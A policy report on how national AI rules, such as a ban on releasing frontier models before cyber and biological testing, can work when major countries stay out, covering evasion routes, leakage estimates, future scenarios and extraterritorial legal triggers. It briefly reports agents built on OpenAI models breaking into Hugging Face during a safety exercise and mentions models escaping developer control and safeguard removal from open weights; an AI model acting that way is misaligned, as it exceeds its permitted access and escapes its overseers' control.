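# Designing national AI rules that work when major countries do not take part

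## How a national AI rule fails when other countries stay out

A national rule on artificial intelligence (AI) is a law for the companies and people who build, sell or use AI systems within a country's jurisdiction, which mostly ends at its border. But AI systems cross borders easily. A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access in dozens more, and anyone with a copy of the model can send it abroad as an ordinary file.

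Governments have begun to legislate anyway. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), by mid-2026 China required a security assessment and a government filing before any public launch, the European Union was phasing in duties to assess and test the most capable models, and several US states had passed their own safety laws. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) notes that international frameworks often serve as guiding principles without legal force. Governments writing national rules for the 2030s should therefore plan for major powers that do not adopt them.

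Three terms describe a country's relation to a given rule. A participating country applies the rule, or one that the rule-maker accepts as equivalent. A non-participating country applies neither, though it may regulate AI heavily in other ways. A third country is neither the maker of the rule nor its main target, but goods, computing power or models can pass through it.

### Models, weights and chips

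The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing computer code, summarising text or generating images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models count as frontier changes as newer ones appear.

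"Frontier" is an awkward word for a legislator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for such laws, defined frontier models by their potential for capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. That definition keeps the law close to its purpose, but somebody must judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development by its aim, which is to extend what AI can do.

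A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a network of simple processing nodes. During training, a program shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights after the network's mistakes. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread it over many specialised chips running in parallel. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training is therefore when a frontier developer most depends on physical goods that a government can count and stop, whereas the finished weights are only data.

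How much control anyone keeps over a model depends on what its developer does with the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) for other software. The provider can monitor use, fix faults and close accounts. It can also set conditions on who may use the model and for what (structured access), or refuse specific countries, companies, nationalities or uses (access denial).

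Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, alter them, and run them on their own or rented computers. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that users can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. They estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests.

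Governments restrict both exports and imports of AI. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign place or person. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in this way since 2022. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that it first applied an export control to AI models on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the US developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models. An import restriction bars or sets conditions on the sale, purchase, hosting or official use of foreign AI products at home. Italy's April 2023 block on ChatGPT, a chatbot from the US company OpenAI, had that effect, although its legal basis was data protection.

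### One rule as a running case

Suppose a country bans the release of any frontier model, whether as a hosted service or as published weights, until the model passes tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. The tests assess whether the model could seriously help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon.

The United States had no rule quite like this in force in late 2026, but proposals had come near it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would require developers to test frontier models and have independent evaluators examine them. A federal judge could suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its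 developer's control. Unlike the running rule, the draft lets a release go ahead unless the government shows such a risk. The lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States* (2026) that federal proposals for compulsory evaluation before release had not become law by late November.

The example rule applies only when a model is released, so a developer may train an untested model and use it internally. Without other measures, the rule binds only those whom the country's courts and inspectors can reach.

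### Five routes round the rule

| Route | How it defeats the running rule | Measure that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers move abroad | The developer releases the untested model from a country without the test | Duties on anyone who serves home customers, wherever based, and export controls on the chips a developer would need abroad |
| Home users reach foreign hosted models | The model runs on foreign servers and the user connects over the internet | Import restrictions on untested hosted services |
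| Home users download foreign weights | A copy of the untested model now sits on a computer at home | Limits on hosting, distributing and commercially using untested weights |
| Products arrive with foreign AI inside | A car, a phone or an office program contains the untested model | Disclosure and testing duties on the importer or seller |
| Harm arrives with no import at all | Someone abroad uses the untested model against people at home | Protection at home, denial of chips, weights and access to likely attackers, and inducements to the other country to test as well |

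Companies do relocate when a rule limits their access to money. Manus, an AI start-up from Wuhan, moved its registration to Singapore in 2025 to avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI. The US company Meta bought it for $2bn, and in April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered both sides to unwind the deal. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* (2026) describes founders who still leave for Singapore, but more discreetly. One firm is registered there and has both Chinese and Singaporean leaders, while contractors in Chengdu do most of the engineering.

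This only partly supports the claim that a safety rule would drive developers out. The article describes American capital as the attraction and mentions nobody leaving to avoid a safety test. Much of what moved was a legal address and some of the staff, which are much easier to move than a hundred thousand chips. Computation can also move, given time. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that a tax on data centres in one place would lead mobile firms to train and run models elsewhere. But under the rule in our running example, a developer that leaves escapes the test only for its foreign customers, provided the rule covers every release to users at home.

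Users get round barriers faster than companies do. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France through the Italian block. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished software version fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, rose, as did use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The size of the disruption is uncertain because the fall shows up in only one of several output measures, and not at all among programmers without a listed organisation, but the evidence of quick evasion is firmer.

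In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied the reverse case, in which the supplier blocks access. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and some other countries. They trained a classifier to recognise wording typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023 it flagged about 12.6% of them, with use 7.7% higher in the countries without legal access. Scientists who write in a foreign language have an unusually strong reason to want such a tool, but the gap persisted when the comparison was limited to Asian countries where English is not an official language. These figures are old and concern a weak model and harmless work. But someone who wants help with a pathogen has more reason to get around a block than a scientist who wants help with an abstract, so the finding is a bigger problem for the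 running rule than for most others.

Users can download open-weight models without even having to disguise who they are. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. The share of new adaptations built on Chinese base models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that among AI research papers that used a single, open-weight model family, 60.5% used a Chinese one, and about half used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. So if China does not apply the running rule, the rule misses a large part of the open-weight supply. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but people who already have copies can post them elsewhere.

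Those adaptations can also bring foreign AI into a country inside other products. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A company that buys a customer-service program from a Singaporean vendor may not know who developed the underlying model. Before regulators can enforce the running rule in such cases, they have to decide whether an adapted copy of an untested foreign model counts as a new release and, if so, who is responsible for it.

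The last route is harm that starts abroad and needs no buyer, user or importer at home. A foreign attacker can use an untested model against a hospital's computers, and a disease released in one country can spread to others. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A country cannot prevent these harms by regulating its own market. It can screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare its responses to cyberattacks, though there is little evidence yet of how well most such defences work against AI-enabled threats.

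### Leakage, and when a rule is worth having alone

AI regulators worry that activity they restrict will move to other countries, which climate policy calls leakage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the fall in emissions inside them. For AI, leakage is the share of an activity stopped at home that reappears in non-participating countries. Because leakage does not measure who is harmed, calculating the harm at home also requires the share of the displaced activity's harm that returns to the home country.

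An illustrative example uses invented figures. The running rule stops 100 units of risky activity, each of which would have caused one unit of harm at home. Of these, 60 reappear abroad, so leakage is 0.6. Half the harm from those 60 returns home through the other four routes, which makes 30 units. The net reduction is

100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 70.

Different values for the two shares give very different results:

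| Leakage | 0.2 of the harm returns | 0.5 returns | All of it returns | 1.5 times the harm returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98 | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

Even with complete leakage, a rule keeps half its effect if half the harm stays abroad. The last column covers cases where displacement makes the activity more dangerous, for example because a developer drops safeguards after moving that it would have kept had it stayed. If leakage multiplied by the returning share exceeds 1, the rule increases the harm to the country that adopted it. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns of this kind of result when it says a regime could be counterproductive if it pushes companies towards laxer jurisdictions.

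A positive net reduction in harm is not enough to justify a rule, because rules also bring product delays, testing fees and lost business. If these losses equal 40 units of harm, the rule is worth adopting alone only while the product of the two shares stays below 0.6. The first example meets this test, with a product of 0.3. With leakage of 0.9 and 70% of the harm returning, the product is 0.63, the net reduction falls to 37 units and the rule fails.

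One model of the Kyoto Protocol, which the IPCC cites, put carbon leakage at 10.5%, with a range of 5 to 15%. The rate also changes with time. The same IPCC assessment reports a US estimate for tree-planting of 39% in the first two decades and 24% over the following ones. There is no reason to expect AI to fall in the same range. Users can open an account on a foreign chatbot in minutes, much faster than a steelworks can move, so leakage through users could be high within days while leakage through developers builds up over years. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* argues that failing to tell types of leakage apart leads to badly designed climate measures, and the same applies to AI rules.

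The calculation also leaves out foreign activity that the rule never displaced. Suppose that developers abroad were already producing 200 units, and half of the harm from those units reached the country. Total harm at home before the rule was then 200 units. The rule still removes 70 units, leaving 130, but that is now a cut of 35%. For a country with few frontier developers, this existing foreign activity matters more than leakage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict and broad UK rules might deny citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, and that doing nothing would leave them with limited tools to defend themselves.

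The weakest assumption is that harm adds up unit by unit. This is roughly true for hosted services, where each misuse needs its own access, but not for open-weight models, because a single release abroad supplies everyone. Stopping 99 dangerous releases out of 100 may therefore achieve little beyond delay. The delay is still useful because defenders can use the diffusion lag, the time before a capability becomes available from a source outside the rule. Even so, the 70 in the example is probably too generous for open-weight models.

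### Can one country act alone?

Many in industry and government doubt that a national AI rule can work when other countries stay out. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance duties could damage US national security by slowing progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this warning and disputes it. An article from the United Nations University, which has no AI product to sell, shares part of the concern, warning that countries may compete by loosening their rules if avoiding safety audits becomes a competitive advantage. In Washington, the usual argument is that the United States cannot regulate AI because China will not.

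Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that China already regulates AI, with more than 700 large models through its filing procedure by the end of 2025. This is a good reply to the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but a weaker one to the problem of leakage, because they do not show that the Chinese assessment includes tests like those in this report's example rule. A country can regulate AI heavily and still not take part in that rule.

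Predictions that companies will move abroad also deserve some skepticism when they come from those who would bear the cost. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, says that companies amplify the risk of carbon leakage to win delays, exemptions and compensation, and that evidence of climate policy forcing them abroad is lacking. The group is not neutral in that dispute, and the modelled rates above are not zero, but they are far below what would make the policy pointless.

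The opposite view is that a country with a large enough market can set rules for the rest of the world. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect, after the EU's record with product rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which foreign firms choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. In their model, a company facing a new rule complies, evades it or leaves the market, and it is more likely to comply as evasion becomes more expensive relative to compliance. They doubt that the effect will hold for AI in the short to medium term, because Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe and governments treat AI as a matter of national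 power.

A country that dominates the supply of chips can still restrict developers that move abroad, because they need chips wherever they go. The US has used this power against China, but Chinese clients have leased, copied or smuggled restricted chips in large quantities, Hindustan Times reports. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the restrictions pushed China to build cheaper open models and give them away. They infer this from the timing. The gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed, but that alone cannot show how far Chinese developers would have got with an unrestricted supply of chips.

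Under this report's example rule, a large home market influences what developers release abroad more than the record of delayed launches suggests, but only for some models. A developer that wants to sell in the home market has to test its model once, and the result holds for the same model everywhere, so it gains little by releasing an untested version in other countries. If the model fails, the developer can repair it for everyone, or withhold it from the home market and release it elsewhere. These failed models are the ones the rule exists to stop. If the penalty is exclusion of that single model from the home market, the developer loses little by releasing it abroad. If the penalty were exclusion of all the developer's products, it would lose much more, and the loss would grow with the size of the home market.

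## What the rules of the 2030s could look like

How much the running rule leaks depends on what other governments require while it is in force. In late 2026, none of the major AI powers applied that rule, but all of them regulated AI for their own purposes. Their laws in the 2030s will probably develop from existing ones.

### The position in late 2026

The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to assess the risks, run adversarial tests (in which testers try to make the model misbehave) and report serious incidents. The powers to enforce these duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The duties also apply to foreign developers that sell in the EU, but no developer needs official approval before releasing a model. The EU has postponed a separate set of duties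 on "high-risk" uses such as hiring to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US federal government relies on promises from companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

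The binding US rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). It imposes duties related to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026.

The Trump administration has tried to stop the states, with mixed results. In February 2026 White House officials called a Utah bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But in July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike out a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors proposed in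 November 2026 that stricter state laws should survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Another government cannot safely assume that the United States will be inside or outside the running rule in 2032.

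China already requires approval through its security assessment and filing, a step that the EU and the US federal government lack. Products must show their filing numbers, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. The running rule needs a similar system of approval and enforcement, but with different tests.

An older comparison of 11 AI rulebooks by Fritz and Giardini shows how much two strict regimes can differ. They matched 70 types of requirement to principles that 47 governments had endorsed. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness, and the EU 15%. Both regulated discrimination, but China told providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, while the EU banned practices such as social scoring and required providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring for bias. Neither set of duties would show whether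 a model can help someone make a pathogen, so a Chinese developer could satisfy every rule at home and have no results to give a regulator who applies the running rule.

Labels such as "strict" and "light" hide this. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, lists China with the United States and Singapore among countries that favour growth through light regulation, while Graylin and Rosenwasser rate nearly every Chinese measure they examine as already enforced. The two describe different laws. A legislator learns more by asking whether a particular country requires a particular test.

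Most countries have no frontier developer to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty governments in that position, up to 30 July 2026. It includes the EU because no European developer had trained a model above California's threshold. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse it. No government in the sample outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

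A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found a similar pattern across 24 countries. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led it, with contributions from Chinese AI companies. Most of the countries had built institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Many governments could therefore formally join the running rule long before they could carry out its tests.

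In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to exchange views on AI risks and to open a channel for warnings about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call AI. The US version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI of any level. The September talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November round to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would not commit either government to using them.

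### What moves countries from one arrangement to another

Lancieri and colleagues describe four arrangements that could result from the contest between governments and companies. Many local regimes can coexist if governments tolerate some evasion, but only while compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling the same product everywhere. As the differences between regimes become more expensive, companies begin to ask for harmonisation, by treaty or by mutual recognition. Merger control moved in this direction because one country's veto could block a worldwide deal.

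One power's rules can also spread through the Brussels Effect, in which companies follow the strictest rule everywhere because making separate versions would cost more. This can happen if other governments do not push back. Separate blocs form when governments care enough about controlling AI to accept smaller markets and duplicated work. These drawbacks can later push allied countries towards common rules.

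Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence over computing power and data but cooperate where it benefits them. Part of their evidence has not held up, because the Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws, which they saw as a sign that US rules would follow the industry's wishes. Their expectation about computing power has been more accurate. On 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

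Harmonisation can also weaken rules. Lancieri and colleagues regard this as the main danger, because companies might persuade governments to agree on weak rules. A common standard therefore doesn't prove that the rule already in force has prevailed.

Whether one power's rules can spread depends on how easily a developer can comply in one market only. Schwab and colleagues present two arguments about this. The first is that compliance with AI rules mostly means paperwork, so a company can send full risk documents to European customers and a thin version elsewhere, while the model stays the same. Privacy law spread more easily because companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would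 cost too much.

Whether the running rule spreads abroad depends on what the law accepts as a repair. Suppose a model fails the biological test. If the developer can pass by adding a filter for domestic customers only, customers abroad will still get the dangerous version. If it has to retrain the model, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere. A legislator who wants the rule to spread should therefore prefer fixes to the model over fixes to the local service, even if fixing the model takes longer.

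In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether divided institutions are a problem at all, comparing a single international body with many overlapping ones. A central body would have more authority and avoid duplicated work, but it could also be slow and brittle, and strict terms might keep important countries from joining. They expected institutions to remain fragmented and thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

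*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews the book Maas has since written on the subject. Chesterman accepts that overlapping institutions leave room to experiment and learn from one another. But he objects that Maas keeps asking what "we" should do, although the main decisions about frontier AI rest with a few companies in a few countries, whose interests differ. He cites a 2024 UN count in which seven states belonged to all seven leading AI initiatives and a hundred belonged to none.

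Chesterman's point is more useful to someone drafting a national rule. Overlapping institutions help if they let a regulator use another country's test or incident data, but neither they nor another forum would do anything about a developer that no participating government can reach.

Chesterman also argues that major changes in international institutions usually need a crisis. That claim had a small test in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. By the end of September, the US and China had agreed on a warning channel but not on common tests. An incident that killed people might lead them to agree on more, but a rule for the 2030s should work without such an incident.

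### Four conditions to test a rule against

The four scenarios below are meant for testing a draft rule. They are not forecasts, and the 2030s may combine elements of them. "Outside" means outside the running rule.

| Scenario | Who makes advanced chips | Who makes frontier models | Who stays outside | Route that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two technology blocs | The US and its allies for one bloc, China for the other | The US and China | The rival bloc, and third countries that buy from both | Harm arrives with no import |
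| Coalition without one major power | Mainly the US and its allies | The US and China, one of them inside the coalition | China, or the United States | Downloads if China is outside, foreign hosted models if the US is |
| Many local regimes with strong open-weight models | Several countries, with few limits on sales | The US and China, with open-weight developers elsewhere close behind | Most countries, each with its own rules | Home users download foreign weights |
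| Partial US-China bargain | The US and its allies, and China | The US and China | Everyone else | Developers move abroad |

### Two technology blocs

In this world the US and its allies keep advanced chips from China, China makes its own, and each side shuts the other's models out of its market. Both governments have taken steps in this direction. Chinese officials tried to steer demand to Chinese manufacturers by discouraging developers from buying the US-designed H200 chip, although it outperformed the domestic chips available to them. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would keep restrictions on advanced chips, perhaps selling older ones, and acknowledged that China would then develop its own, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

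Leakage through ordinary users would be fairly low here, since market barriers already keep most of them away from the rival's models. But the running rule would fail against attackers. A developer that uses Chinese chips and sells nothing in the US-led bloc needs nothing that the bloc could withhold, so neither fines nor exclusion would make it test its models. A draft rule should be judged by how much harm it prevents when the other side has equally capable models and no reason to cooperate, which will depend mostly on protection at home.

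The clearest evidence for this scenario in 2027-2029 would be a Chinese developer training a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips, with independent tests confirming that the model performs at the frontier. A US requirement that chip buyers in third countries exclude Chinese models would also support it. A large and lasting return of advanced US chips to the Chinese market would count against it.

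### A coalition without one major power

Here a group of countries applies the running rule and accepts the results of one another's tests, while either China or the United States stays out. If China stays out, the coalition contains the US developers and most of the advanced chip industry, but its citizens can still download Chinese models. If the United States stays out, the members have to decide whether to refuse US-hosted models that their companies use every day.

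That refusal is the hard part for a draft rule. If the major country outside the coalition has clearly better models, businesses will press for exemptions, and users will look for ways around the block, as users did in Italy. A rule fails this test if the coalition drops it after six months of complaints.

Declarations are weak evidence that a coalition is forming. At the 2025 Paris summit, 62 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, and the statement did not require anyone to test a model. The evidence would be stronger if several of the twenty governments Schwab and colleagues discuss turned guidance into binding duties on developers, or if two regulators accepted each other's test results for an actual model release.

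The US position could change twice before 2030, first with the new Congress in 2027 and then with a new president in January 2029. A federal law on testing would be stronger evidence of a lasting change than another executive measure. Chesterman notes that the Biden administration introduced a rule controlling the weights of some closed models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce those controls and moved to rescind the rule.

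### Many local regimes with strong open-weight models

In this scenario, as is largely true today, countries keep separate rules for separate purposes, chips are fairly easy to buy, and open-weight models stay a few months behind the best closed ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a platform that directs users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure overstates their share among all users, because people on such a platform have chosen to shop around, but it does show how quickly these users switch models.

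If strong models are free to download, the running rule would do little more than delay most dangerous capabilities. Products containing foreign AI would be the next largest gap, because local companies everywhere would build on the same free models. A draft passes if the delay is long enough for defenders to repair software or improve screening, and if the benefits of that delay outweigh the burdens of the rule. Laws that punish misuse, which Schwab and colleagues found to be the most common kind of prohibition, would still work against offenders at home.

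The main indicator for this scenario is the gap between open and closed models. The scenario becomes more likely if that gap stays under a year through 2029 and developers keep publishing their strongest weights. It would become less likely if China's government adopted its draft controls on model exports and applied them to the country's leading open-weight developers.

### A partial US-China bargain

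If the US and China each required cyber and biological tests before any frontier release, and no other country did, the rule would cover nearly all of today's frontier developers even without a world treaty. To avoid the tests, a developer would have to find a third country with enough chips, electricity and money. Relocation matters less in the other scenarios, where an untested model can come from a major power that already has all three.

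Leakage would therefore depend largely on where data centres are located. Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow US companies to build data centres overseas. Whatever its original purpose, that policy would leave developers fewer places to move if it lasted into the 2030s. Chips already abroad would still be a problem, as would developers just below the frontier, who could eventually reach the capabilities that the tests are meant to detect.

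Countries outside the two powers' bargain would import safer models without having chosen the tests. A British or Brazilian regulator might not see the results, and the two powers could set a threshold that ignores risks that only other countries face. A good draft rule for these countries would be able to use the two powers' results without depending on them entirely.

So far the two governments have agreed on little that resembles this. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment does not require testing any model. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel needs domestic reporting duties in both countries and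 an agreed threshold for a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Progress on those practical points would be the first evidence to look for in 2027. A published list of common tests would be much stronger evidence, especially if one government then held back a domestic model that failed them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He will look right if the talks have produced only further statements by 2029.

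## Writing national duties that reach foreign developers

In each of those four scenarios, some frontier developers are based in countries that do not apply the running rule. A legislator can still impose duties on them directly, through a law that binds anyone whose AI has a connection to the country specified in the law. This connection, called the legal trigger, determines which developers the law covers and affects whether the government has any way to make them obey.

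### Four places to attach the rule

| Trigger | What it catches under the running rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model in the country | Home developers, even those that sell only abroad, and foreign developers that rent home data centres | Every model trained abroad |
| The developer offers the model to people in the country | Foreign hosted models and foreign weights, if home users are among the intended customers | Models offered only abroad, and models that a company uses only internally |
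| Someone uses the model's output in the country | Foreign firms that run an untested model abroad and send the results in | Attacks, and results whose origin nobody can trace |
| The model causes harm in the country | Attacks and accidents from anywhere | Dangers that have not yet caused harm, and culprits nobody can identify |

A training trigger is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can reach the staff and the chips. But a developer could escape it by training abroad and still selling to the same customers. Used alone, it would therefore encourage the relocation that the rule's critics predict. It works better alongside another trigger, to stop domestic developers from releasing untested models only to foreigners.

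An offer trigger suits the running rule best. The developer has chosen to deal with the country and usually earns money there, and the duty applies before anyone gets hurt. Deciding what counts as an offer is difficult, because people can open almost any website from anywhere. Contracts with home companies, local prices and acceptance of local payment cards would be reasonable signs. A developer that blocks home users should not be held responsible for every person who gets around the block, but the law could require it to take reasonable steps against obvious evasion.

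The use of a model's output in a country is a poor trigger for requiring the developer to test the model before release. Suppose a consultancy in Singapore uses an untested model to rank job applicants for a client in Berlin. The model's developer may not know that the rankings reached Germany. A duty on the consultancy makes sense, but a duty on the developer would cover practically every model in the world. A duty triggered by harm comes too late to prevent the first injury, but harm can trigger duties to report incidents and pay compensation.

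### How the EU AI Act reaches abroad

The EU's AI Act combines several of these triggers. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, amended text). "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time. The provider need not charge for the model, as White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out, so free weights can count.

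The Act also applies when the output of an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, is used in the EU. This rule does not cover the general-purpose models inside those products. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for Europeans, the Commission normally treats the original developer as the model's provider, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company that built the product becomes the provider instead. Developers do write such exclusions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, withheld the rights to its image-handling models from companies based in the EU.

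The Commission's approach makes one of the two companies responsible for the model, though both may be based outside the EU. Under the running rule, that company could be a ten-person software company, which would have to test a frontier model for biological risks without having trained it or seen the training data. Few such companies could do this, so for them the duty would amount to a ban.

A foreign provider also needs an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that the authorities can contact. Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on privacy and medical devices already use the same arrangement. Article 22 requires a representative for high-risk systems and Article 54 for general-purpose models. Under Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documents for ten years and hands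 them over on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Open-source models are exempt from Article 54 unless they pose systemic risk.

This makes information easier to get, but it gives the Commission few assets to seize. Providers owe the fines for breaking the model rules, and Article 54 does not make the representative pay them. A national law could go further and require the representative to share liability, or the developer to deposit money in the country. Representatives would then charge more and might refuse risky clients, and a refusal would be a useful warning to the regulator.

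Under Article 23, an importer must also check, before selling a foreign high-risk system, that the provider has completed the required assessment, drawn up the documents and appointed a representative. These checks matter less for frontier models than they appear to, because the importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models, as Freshfields notes. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. The running rule could fill the gap by requiring the first domestic company that hosts or sells a foreign model to hold proof of the model's test results.

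Article 55's duties for providers of models with systemic risk are the closest to the running rule. They include adversarial testing with state-of-the-art methods and reducing the risks, as RGPD's *Article 55* sets out. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes that figure as under review. A provider can follow a voluntary code of practice or show the Commission that it complies in another way.

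A provider that has done all this may release its model without waiting for permission, so the Commission has to act afterwards. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request, or refuses access for an evaluation, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change the amount.

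If the rule required developers to test a model before release, releasing it without a test result would itself be the offence. The regulator would not have to prove, while people were already using the model, that it was dangerous.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

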